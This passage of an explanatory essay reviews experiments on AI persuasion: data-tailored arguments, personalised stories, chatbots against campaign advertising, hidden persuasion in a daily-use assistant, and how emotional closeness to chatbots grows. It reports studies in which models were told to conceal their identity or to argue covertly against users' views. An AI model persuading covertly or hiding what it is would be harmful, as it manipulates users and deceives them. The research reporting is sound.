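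Xu and colleagues' results suggest that messages like C are common. People generally preferred the down-to-earth version of the flu vaccine message, regardless of how open they were. In another experiment, people tended to prefer outgoing language for music festivals and kind, cooperative language for donations, whatever their personality. An LLM trained on a lot of advertising probably uses such language even without information about the reader.

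This explanation fits the overall results fairly well. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4's general messages were already persuasive, and tailoring seems to have led it to use less of its best material. Later models might tailor better, as Hackenburg and Margetts expected, but they also write better general arguments. The British study included several later models, and using personal data still made them only slightly more persuasive.

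People might also resist a message when they notice that it is aimed at them, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite evidence that they think less of such messages. Their own participants were 3 percentage points more likely to recognise the tailored messages as AI-written, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to hide its identity and its use of personal data.

But noticing the tailoring doesn't seem to be enough to cancel its effect. In three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings alongside political advertisements tailored to personality. The tailored advertisements still had an advantage. If an explicit warning doesn't remove the benefit of tailoring, a vague suspicion is unlikely to explain why so many experiments found little or no benefit.

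### Personal data and ordinary replies

Another reason personal data add little to a conversation is that the persuader adapts to the person's replies anyway. Data-based tailoring uses facts the persuader has before the conversation starts, whereas responsiveness means answering what the person says during it. A chatbot can be responsive without knowing anything about the person in advance.

Suppose a chatbot with no personal data tells the father about quicker deliveries. He replies that he doesn't run a business but does worry about his son's asthma. The chatbot can then turn to air quality. A chatbot with a file on him could have started with air quality, but that would save one exchange in a conversation of perhaps seven.

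The British study's 0.43 points therefore measure what personal data add to a conversation that is already responsive, not the full difference between treating people as individuals and treating them all alike. The same is true of the Reddit experiment, where even the "generic" replies answered a post in which the person had explained their opinion, an explanation that is often more useful than knowing their age.

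It is harder to say how much responsiveness itself contributes. In the British study, conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than 200-word messages, but they were also longer. Argyle and colleagues detected no advantage for six-turn conversations with GPT-4 over a single message from it. The conversations were short, and GPT-4 produced much the same arguments in both formats.

Argyle and colleagues also tested motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. Because the reasons come from the person, this is about as individual as persuasion can be. The researchers expected it to work best, but it was often the weakest method, and on immigration it had no detectable effect on attitudes. In these conversations, GPT-4 offered no arguments or information. Listening to people may do little to persuade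 them unless the persuader uses what they say to give them a relevant reason.

When an assistant has a long memory, using personal data is harder to distinguish from responding to what the user says. If the father mentioned his son's asthma in March and the assistant brings it up in June, the assistant is using stored data, but it is also responding to something he said. Memory gives the assistant an advantage mainly when it includes something the user wouldn't mention in the current conversation. For example, the man with the savings might ask about investment funds without saying that he resents his bank.

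None of these experiments gave an LLM that kind of information. They used demographic facts, personality traits or a short explanation of one opinion, and in most of them participants had never met the persuader before. Their results suggest that a campaign is unlikely to gain much by tailoring a good political argument to a few demographic facts. They are much weaker evidence about an assistant that has months of private conversations to draw on.

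A direct test would recruit people who had used an assistant for months and have it argue for the same policy to all of them. The assistant would keep its memory of some people and start with no memory of others. A third group could talk to an assistant with somebody else's memories, to measure how much less persuasive it is when it gets a person wrong. With the scatter assumed earlier, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 2,450 people in each group.

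## Stories written for one reader

Most of the tailoring experiments gave people an argument that suited them. An AI can also use what it knows about someone to write a story whose main character shares that person's job, worries or family circumstances. Stories seem to persuade differently from arguments, so the small gains from tailoring arguments don't show whether tailoring stories works.

### How stories persuade

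Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define it as a blend of attention, mental imagery and feeling focused on the story's events. Their questionnaire includes questions about whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered.

In most of their experiments, people read a true story about a psychiatric patient stabbing a girl to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed they were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied, and the fewer parts of it struck them as false. People who already held those beliefs may simply have found the story more gripping. But in a further experiment, with a different story and 258 readers, the researchers gave some people instructions that made them less absorbed, and those people agreed less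 with the beliefs the story implied.

Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers argue back less, experience the events almost as if they had lived through them, and grow attached to the characters. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner, who extended the elaboration likelihood model to stories in 2002, similarly argued that following a plot leaves readers little attention for objecting to its message. Identifying with a character, which means taking on that character's goals and point of view, lowers resistance further. Readers of a good story may be concentrating hard on what happens next rather than on whether the message is true.

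The evidence that stories persuade better than statistics is more consistent when the aim is to get someone to do something, such as book an appointment, than when it is to change their attitudes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of research on health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, also found that stories increased people's intention to act, as well as their sense of risk. Other meta-analyses found that stories had more influence on attitudes too, so that question is unsettled.

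### Fitting a story to its reader

A human author would need hours to write a separate story for every reader, but an LLM can do it in seconds. Suppose a clinic has a short story that encourages people to get a flu jab, and asks an LLM to rewrite it for two patients. One is a 26-year-old warehouse worker who fears that a sore arm will make him miss a shift. The other is a 71-year-old retired teacher who is afraid of needles and often looks after her baby grandson.

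| Feature | Original | For the warehouse worker | For the retired teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main character (changed) | Anna, 45, an office worker | Danny, 28, who loads lorries at night | Margaret, 70, who used to teach |
| Setting (changed) | An office | A depot before Christmas | Her daughter's kitchen, with the baby asleep |
| Dilemma (changed) | She keeps forgetting to book | He can't afford to miss a shift | She dreads needles and is embarrassed to admit it |
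| Turning point (changed) | A colleague falls ill | He books the jab for the start of his days off | She tells the nurse, who lets her lie down |
| Medical facts (unchanged) | The jab lowers the risk of flu and can cause a sore arm | The same | The same |

This is harmless if the clinic makes clear that it invented Danny and Margaret. Presenting Danny as a real patient would be deceptive, because his experience would look like evidence. The clinic might not gain much from the lie, since Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to its effect.

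Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, matched the story's dilemma to the reader's more closely than they matched the character's age or background. They asked 31 people aged 61 to 82 about a health habit they wanted to start or keep up. An LLM identified what kind of support each person needed, picked a practical strategy, and made that strategy the turning point of a first-person story. Participants found these stories more relatable and relevant than two fixed ones. However, both fixed stories were about eating, so someone who struggled to keep up a walking habit was comparing a story about walking with one about food. Matching the topic may have been enough to produce the benefit.

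It is unclear whether a closer match between a story and its reader makes the story more absorbing. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study in which 152 students read about a gay man's return to his college fraternity, found that readers with relevant knowledge or experience were more absorbed. But Green and Brock describe absorbed readers as temporarily distant from their own lives, and a story full of the reader's own circumstances could keep reminding them of those lives.

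### AI-written and human-written stories

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 students and ChatGPT the same 100 topics for short stories. Each of 380 readers then read one of the 200 stories without knowing who had written it. Readers were slightly more absorbed in the students' stories (4.90 out of 7, compared with 4.65 for ChatGPT's) but enjoyed both equally.

The students used words such as "I" and "me" far more often than ChatGPT did. In the analysis by Appel and colleagues, this difference in personal pronouns accounted for about 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption. If pronouns were the cause, the remedy would be to tell the LLM to write in the first person, as Quan and colleagues did. ChatGPT was also running on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model far weaker than current ones.

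In three experiments reported in *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024), GPT-4's stories were often as absorbing and persuasive as human-written stories from earlier research, and readers generally argued less against GPT-4's. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu describes AI as good at consistent, coherent writing but worse than people at writing engaging stories. Perhaps a coherent story gives sceptical readers less to object to, even if it doesn't engage them.

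### What an author label does

A story's effect on readers can depend more on whether they believe an AI wrote it than on whether one did. Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, put different author labels on the same stories. The AI label reduced absorption by about 0.45 standard deviations for stories set in the present, roughly twice the gap between the students' stories and ChatGPT's, and by less for science fiction. Chu and Liu found that an AI label also made readers argue back more and agree less with the story's message.

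The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people, in which disclosing AI authorship lowered ratings of creative writing by an average of 6.2 per cent. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the drop.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings, but the study may have been too small to detect one. The 254 people in the analysis read a story of about 200 words and rated it 4.72 out of 7 on average if it carried a human author's name, and 4.52 if it carried an AI's. The difference is about 4 per cent, close to the Michigan figure. The analysis excluded another 43 people, about one reader in seven, who couldn't correctly recall the author information. Because some readers forget or miss labels, the effect would probably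 be even smaller in everyday use.

Lower ratings don't necessarily change what people do. Abel and Johnson found that participants rated a story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but would give up just as much money and working time to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for a story by an AI than for one by a person.

Chu and Liu's result doesn't contradict Tomaino's finding that people argue back less against an AI, because Tomaino's finding applied only to conversations. An assistant's users already know that an AI is writing to them, so they may resist its stories more than readers resist a campaign's unlabelled ones.

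### Stories about the reader's own struggles

Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Perfectly to a Tee*, tested personalised stories on 346 people aged 18 to 25, half of them paid online workers and half university students. Each person chose one of six common negative thoughts, such as having achieved less than others, and described their own situation. They then read, at random, either a human-written story about someone with the same thought or a version that GPT-4 had adapted to their description. Participants rated how strongly they believed the thought, from 1 to 7, before and after reading.

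| Measure | Workers, human story | Workers, personalised story | Students, human story | Students, personalised story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in the negative thought | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| How relatable the story was | 5.16 | 5.75 | 4.48 | 5.05 |
| How authentic the story was | 5.03 | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.29 |

Both groups found the personalised stories more relatable, but only the online workers showed a detectable extra fall in belief. The study can't show that personalisation caused the extra fall, because GPT-4 may also have made the stories clearer, and no participant read a story that GPT-4 had adapted to someone else's struggles.

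Some participants thought their stories matched their own lives too closely. The stories repeated examples they had just typed in, and they doubted that another person had been through exactly the same thing. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the researchers had told GPT-4 to introduce each story as "someone's experience".

The study measured people's impressions of the stories and their belief in a thought that was troubling them, but not political views or purchases. Participants had signed up for an activity about managing negative thoughts, so they had little reason to resist the message, while a voter or customer may have more.

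### Personalised stories about policy

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how personalised stories affect policy views by having people write about themselves with an AI's help. The system asked for details of a participant's life, wrote an opening scene and planned how events would affect that person. It then suggested the next few words whenever the participant paused.

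In the first experiment, 333 people wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment because of cuts to science funding. In the second, 298 people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Some of the other participants read an expert-written story on the same issue, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much more the personalised stories increased support for the policy, in standard deviations.

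| Comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| With an expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| With unrelated writing | 0.10 (not detectable) | 0.67 |

If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, 0.54 is about 13 points, which is a large effect. But the expert-written stories used for comparison were not very persuasive. Subtracting one row from the other gives their effect relative to unrelated writing, which was only about 0.13 standard deviations (0.67 − 0.54) on satellites and −0.06 (0.10 − 0.16) on science funding. Neither experiment included a general argument based on facts.

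It is also unclear how much personalisation contributed, because Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test the writing task without it. Participants accepted only 4,068 of the system's 23,496 suggestions, and people who put a case into their own words may persuade themselves of it, as the debaters against GPT-4 seem to have done. The analysis suggests that the stories worked mainly by making the issue feel close to the participant's own life, and less through absorption, although the researchers measured closeness and absorption without randomly varying either. If so, these stories would differ from the ones Green and Brock studied.

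Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation more cleanly in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They gave 1,654 American parents descriptions of two possible climates in 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report, some read a letter GPT-4 had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, and some read a GPT-4 letter in the voice of their own child, which used the child's name, age, gender and location.

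Both letters increased empathy with people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to a tree-planting charity. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. Compared with the factual report, the child's letter changed policy support by −0.05 points on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from −0.25 to 0.14 (about −4 to 2 points on a 0–100 scale), so a large benefit is unlikely. The letters also made the better future seem less likely, which may have offset some of the effect of the extra empathy.

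Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only parents who had opened both descriptions, which left 659 in the report group but 480 in the child's-letter group. The groups may therefore no longer have been alike.

Experiments on persuasive conversation don't suggest that stories have a special advantage either. LLMs were more persuasive when instructed to supply facts than when instructed to tell stories, and human persuaders who relied on stories, values or questions did no better than those who relied on information. But the human persuaders' short messages left little room for a plot, and the LLMs weren't instructed to build a story around the listener's life. *ARGUS* (2026) found that arguments that were more like stories persuaded people more often on the Reddit forum used in the secret experiment. This is only a correlation, and people with a relevant story to tell may also know more about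 the subject.

There is therefore very little direct evidence that personalised AI stories persuade better than generic arguments. The letters experiment made that comparison and found no benefit, while the more favourable studies compared personalised stories with other stories and changed several things at once. All of these studies relied on a few details that participants supplied for the study. An assistant with personal information about the man with the savings could tell him about another tenant who fell out with the same bank, moved his money into the fund and felt better for it. None of these experiments shows whether he would be more likely to invest after that story than after a plain description of the fund.

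## AI conversation compared with mass advertising

Campaigns and companies mostly buy advertisements to persuade millions of people, because skilled canvassers are scarce and slow. Even an AI that outperforms canvassers would change little if advertising still persuaded more people for the same money. AI conversation might do better than advertising per person, per dollar or in total, and the evidence differs for each.

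### Why an advertisement moves few people

Suppose the congestion-charge campaign shows everyone in the city a 30-second video about children's lungs. The shopkeeper has no children and wonders how much he would pay to drive his van. The video doesn't mention vans, and he has no way to ask about them. He is also waiting for a football clip to start, so he may not be listening.

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The video can fail at either step. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

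People respond much more when they have to pay attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid Americans to watch a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later.

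The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of such an effect would survive if people saw the message as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. If the median is about right, advertisements are weak mainly because people barely attend to them, and less because advertisements can't answer objections.

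### The effect on each person

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during three national election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. In the American experiment, about two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 people talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

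The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes the larger effect as roughly four times that of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. That would put the advertisements' effect at about 1 point, and the pro-Trump chatbot's at only about one and a half times that. Both ratios are rough because the advertising figure comes from earlier experiments with different participants.

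A 4-point shift rarely changes a vote. Someone who moves from 5 to 9 on the scale, for example, still strongly prefers Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

The effects were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved people who opposed a candidate by about 10 points. An experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also found a double-figure effect. One likely reason is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai.

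*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* offers a more direct comparison. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le ran two experiments in 2025 with 19,145 people and seven models. Only the first experiment included an advertisement, a 30- to 60-second campaign video on college fees for undocumented immigrants. The researchers had also planned to show a video against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the screen blank, so they substituted a result from their earlier work and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

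The table shows how many percentage points each persuader added to the share of people who took its side, compared with a control group.

| Persuader | College fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Average of the four models | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 (adjusted from earlier work) |

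All four models beat the video on both issues. But the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, while a speaker says perhaps 75 to 150 words in 30 to 60 seconds. The AI's advantage may come from holding people's attention longer and telling them more, as well as from answering them.

The result also differs from one Chen and colleagues had obtained a few months earlier, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of the same length. The 2026 paper attributes the change to more capable models, which may be right, but the instructions had also changed. The researchers had told the older chatbots, which wrote only about 280 words, to listen, show compassion and build rapport. They told the newer ones either simply to persuade or to use information. Instructions to draw people out also did badly in the British study of 19 models, so better instructions could explain part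 of the improvement.

The second experiment compared newer models with a control group but not with an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Claude models came first in both experiments, so the choice of model seems to matter, though the gaps between models ranked next to each other are often too small to be sure of.

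These experiments also cast doubt on whether the British finding about facts applies generally. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rely on information raised its effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Across all the models, the instruction had no detectable benefit. Without it, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by contacting a politician, and people changed their minds more in conversations with more of these appeals. But the appeals may not have caused the change, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action once the person already agrees.

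### The cost of persuading one voter

Campaigns care about the effect per person mainly because of what it costs to achieve. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot persuades a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a conventional advertisement. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the later journal version gives $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here means one more person who supports the policy on college fees a month later, which is very different from one more vote for a candidate.

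For the advertisement, Chen and colleagues started from the 5-point effect that remained after a month. They assumed that only 1 per cent of it would survive outside the survey, which leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded person for every 2,000 viewings. Campaign practitioners put the price at about $50 per 1,000 viewings during the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. The cost is therefore

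$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to one:

- Advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter.
- Similar advertisements that also offered participants $1 brought this down to $2.64, or $53.
- Paying people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, cost $2.39, or $48.

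The comparison depends almost entirely on how much of the advertisement's effect survives:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per voter persuaded by advertisement |
|---|---|
| 1% (the estimate's assumption) | $100 |
| 2% | $50 |
| 14% (the experts' median) | about $7 |

If advertisements keep much more than 2 per cent of their survey effect, they are cheaper than any of the chatbots. Field evidence doesn't show whether they do, because keeping 1 per cent and keeping 14 per cent both imply real effects of less than one point. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate any expert gave, partly because field studies of campaigns find such small effects and partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

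The assumption that the chatbot keeps its whole effect outside surveys is harder to justify. The researchers noticed that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those on Prolific did. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent of its effect, its price with the unpaid Meta advertisements would be about $526. Newer models are more persuasive, but a chatbot with one and a half times the effect would still cost about $350. The estimate therefore shows only that AI would be moderately cheaper if advertising worked very badly outside surveys and chatbots worked as well outside them as they do inside.

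### How many people a campaign can influence

A simple identity separates the parts of a campaign's total influence:

total influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share that lasts

Suppose a campaign sends an invitation to chat to a million people and 1 per cent accept. The conversation persuades 10 per cent of those who have it, and 40 per cent of that effect lasts until polling day. (All of these figures are invented.) The campaign has then persuaded

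1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 400 people.

Doubling any factor doubles the total, but some factors have more room to improve than others. An AI twice as persuasive, with an effect that never faded, would raise the total to 2,000. Keeping the original AI but getting one person in ten to chat, instead of one in a hundred, would raise it to 4,000.

The 1 per cent is close to what Chen and colleagues observed. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Under the researchers' assumptions, the invitation would persuade 4.4 of every 10,000 people who saw it, while the YouTube advertisement would persuade 5. The chatbot has a much larger effect on each person who talks to it, but so few people do that the totals are similar.

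The researchers estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 people. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million viewers and persuade about 21,000. Most of the difference comes from Meta's larger audience.

### Evidence from the 2026 midterm elections

In September 2026, Simon pointed out that getting people's attention is hard and argued that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Two months later, after the US midterm elections, Tadepalli looked for signs that AI had persuaded voters on a large scale and found none.

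Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in important races. He also points to influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report had gained a real audience, and many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

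Most of this evidence isn't about conversation. An AI-generated video is still a mass advertisement, with one message for everyone and no way to reply, and the influence operations mainly posted to strangers. The polls can also miss by four points for many reasons, which would easily hide a one-point effect, and their figures would already include any persuasion that happened before they were taken.

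Some campaigns used AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters with campaign-approved material, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used the chatbots as a candidate, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but hoped that the texts would make more people feel heard. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the political texting industry expected a revolution, while others expected AI to make no difference to a limited and annoying medium.

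The only response rate Tadepalli gives supports the sceptics. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted answered its chatbot, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long exchanges. Even if the chatbot persuaded one in five of those who replied, which would be a remarkable success, it would change 340 minds, or about a third of one per cent of the people it texted. That effect is small but within the range for political advertising.

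Persuasion could also have happened without anyone measuring it. A campaign could measure its chatbot's effect with a randomised experiment, but none of Tadepalli's figures come from one. Campaigns were also still experimenting in 2026 and may get better at holding people's attention. Both replies are reasonable explanations of how an effect might exist without having been seen, but neither is evidence that it does.

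### Assistants that people already use

An assistant doesn't need to win people's attention as an advertisement does, because people come to it with their own questions. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters asked AI to research their ballots and to help choose a candidate.

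Political campaigns are paying attention to chatbots. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that encourages people to stand for office, said candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines has an incentive to believe this, because he leads a team that built a system for candidates.

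Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an assistant in daily use can exploit this advantage. They built one with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

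- One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second group had an ordinary assistant throughout.
- The third group also had an ordinary assistant, but finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They chose basic income because it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money, and they expected views on it to be fairly easy to change. The table gives the effects in the direction the AI was arguing, with the first row converted to a 0–100 scale.

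| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (points) | about 1 | about 12 |
| Change in the share taking the AI's side on a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

This was partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw a mention.

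Lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap, though. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the entire effect came from those people, they moved about twice as far as the group's average, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats gave more chances to bring up the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats gave few, but they moved no further.

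The hidden arguments were also short, with about 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Many of them appeared days or weeks before participants answered the final survey, whereas the open conversation had only just ended. The persuasion wasn't completely hidden either, as people in the first group were slightly more likely than those in the second to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it just as much.

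An AI assistant reaches a large audience, but its persuasion has to lose most of its effect per conversation to stay unnoticed. The company that runs the assistant could argue more openly, but users would then see what it was doing.

Hidden persuasion could still do harm despite this result. Velez and colleagues compare its effect with that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view candidates, and an assistant's owner could get that effect without buying advertising or disclosing anything. If an assistant had 50 million voters among its users, a shift of 1 percentage point would amount to 500,000 people. The experiment can't distinguish a 1-point shift from no shift, and the effect would probably be smaller on an issue where people have firmer opinions. On the other hand, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and participants knew they were in a study and might see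 persuasive material.

The experiment also provides little evidence about people who ask for political advice, because the assistant then needs no pretext for giving an opinion. Such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation.

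A small share of conversations can still involve a fair number of people. At Anthropic's rates, 1,000 users who each had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have about 400 conversations about the election and ask for a voting recommendation eight times. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually interested in it and therefore hard to persuade. That seems right for most of the 400 conversations, but people who ask an assistant how to vote have probably not decided, so many of them may be easier to persuade.

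Hidden persuasion may also be unusually difficult in politics. People ask assistants what to buy much more readily than how to vote, and a company with something to sell can answer them directly.

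## How people come to trust an assistant emotionally

The man with the savings first used his assistant for a tax return and only later told it about his bad month at work. Research on human relationships suggests how emotional trust could grow out of such use:

1. The assistant is useful, so he keeps coming back.
2. Its replies to his worries make him feel understood.
3. He tells it more about himself.
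4. Supportive replies to what he has confided make him feel closer to it, so he confides more.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, which lasted between a few minutes and a few months.

### From useful help to closeness

Many people seek company or comfort from general-purpose AI assistants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Of these users, most had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship. Heavy users of AI were far more likely than others to have used it this way. Practical use may lead to personal use, but wanting company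 may also lead people to use AI heavily.

People can return to an assistant often merely out of habit. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey of 103 people in China who used companion apps. Their bond with the app rested mainly on trust and on "addiction", the questionnaire's term for what the researchers interpreted as daily routine. The trust was mostly confidence that the app would be available and wouldn't judge them or leak their secrets, which is closer to cognitive than to emotional trust. Average scores for emotional closeness were low, even though they had chosen an app made for companionship.

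Habit, cognitive trust and emotional trust would probably end in different ways. If the man uses his assistant from habit, he might switch to another that opens faster. If he trusts its competence, a serious tax mistake would probably make him stop relying on it. If he trusts it emotionally, he would miss it if he stopped using it, and he might excuse the mistake, as McAllister's account of colleagues suggests.

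In the intimacy process model, which psychologists developed for human relationships, closeness follows when someone discloses something personal and the reply makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies this model to chatbots.

Alessia Telari and colleagues tested the model in two experiments that Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. In one, 163 Italians chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was told to be warm, told to be factual, or given no special instructions. People felt closer to the warm version and more satisfied with the conversation. The version without special instructions did about as well as the factual one, so the chatbot did not produce this closeness by default.

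In the other experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or deeply personal ones. The personal questions led people to disclose more, and people who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive and felt closer to it. But the researchers randomly assigned the questions and the chatbot's tone, not how much people disclosed or how well understood they felt, so these results don't prove that disclosure caused the closeness. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* points out that people may also reveal more simply because a chatbot asks them to.

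A chatbot can also encourage disclosure by appearing to confide in the user. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people exchanged answers to set questions with a partner whose answers had been written in advance by either a person or an LLM. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the LLM than to real people. According to The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections*, the LLM's answers revealed more emotions and experiences, and participants revealed more in return.

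The LLM had no such experiences to reveal, and its answers were written in advance, so they couldn't respond to anything the participant wrote. Apparent openness therefore seems to create some closeness even when the replies aren't responsive.

### Turning a model's friendliness up and down

The best evidence on how attachment develops comes from two randomised trials by Kirk and colleagues, with 3,534 participants in total. The researchers adjusted an LLM's internal activity to vary how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how much it invited a personal bond.

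An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues collected pairs of friendly and distant replies and used them to train a steering vector, which is another list of numbers of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely:

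new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Suppose there were only two activations, (2.0, −1.0), instead of thousands, and the vector was (0.4, 0.6). A dose of 1 would change the activations to (2.4, −0.4), and a dose of −0.5 would change them to (1.8, −1.3).

The researchers steered a version of Llama at five doses from −1 to 1. At higher doses it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal. They chose steering over written instructions because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In a test with simulated users who asked for a change of style partway through, the friendliness of instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while that of steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

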